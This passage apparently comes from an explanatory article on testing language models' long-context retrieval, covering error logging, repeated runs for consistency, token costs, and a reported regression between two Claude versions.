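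For every reply, the tester should keep the retrieved passages and record the type of error, such as a false "not found" or a fabrication.

Testers should also run each question several times. Suppose one model always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in each run. Both average 90%, but over five runs the first gets 90% of the questions right every time and the second only about 59%. The first model's weak points are easier to find and work around. Artificial Analysis reports one of its agent tests, AA-AnalystAgent, as the share of tasks that a model completes in all five attempts.

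With 300 questions, three lengths and five runs, such a test uses 480 million input tokens per model. At AI Central's price for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens at any length, it would cost $2,400 before output charges and any discount for repeated text. A company that cannot afford the full design could run the shorter lengths once and spend most of the budget on the longest. It should repeat the longest part whenever the model changes, because a newer version can be worse. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was worse than 4.6 at reproducing one of eight similar replies from a million-token conversation.
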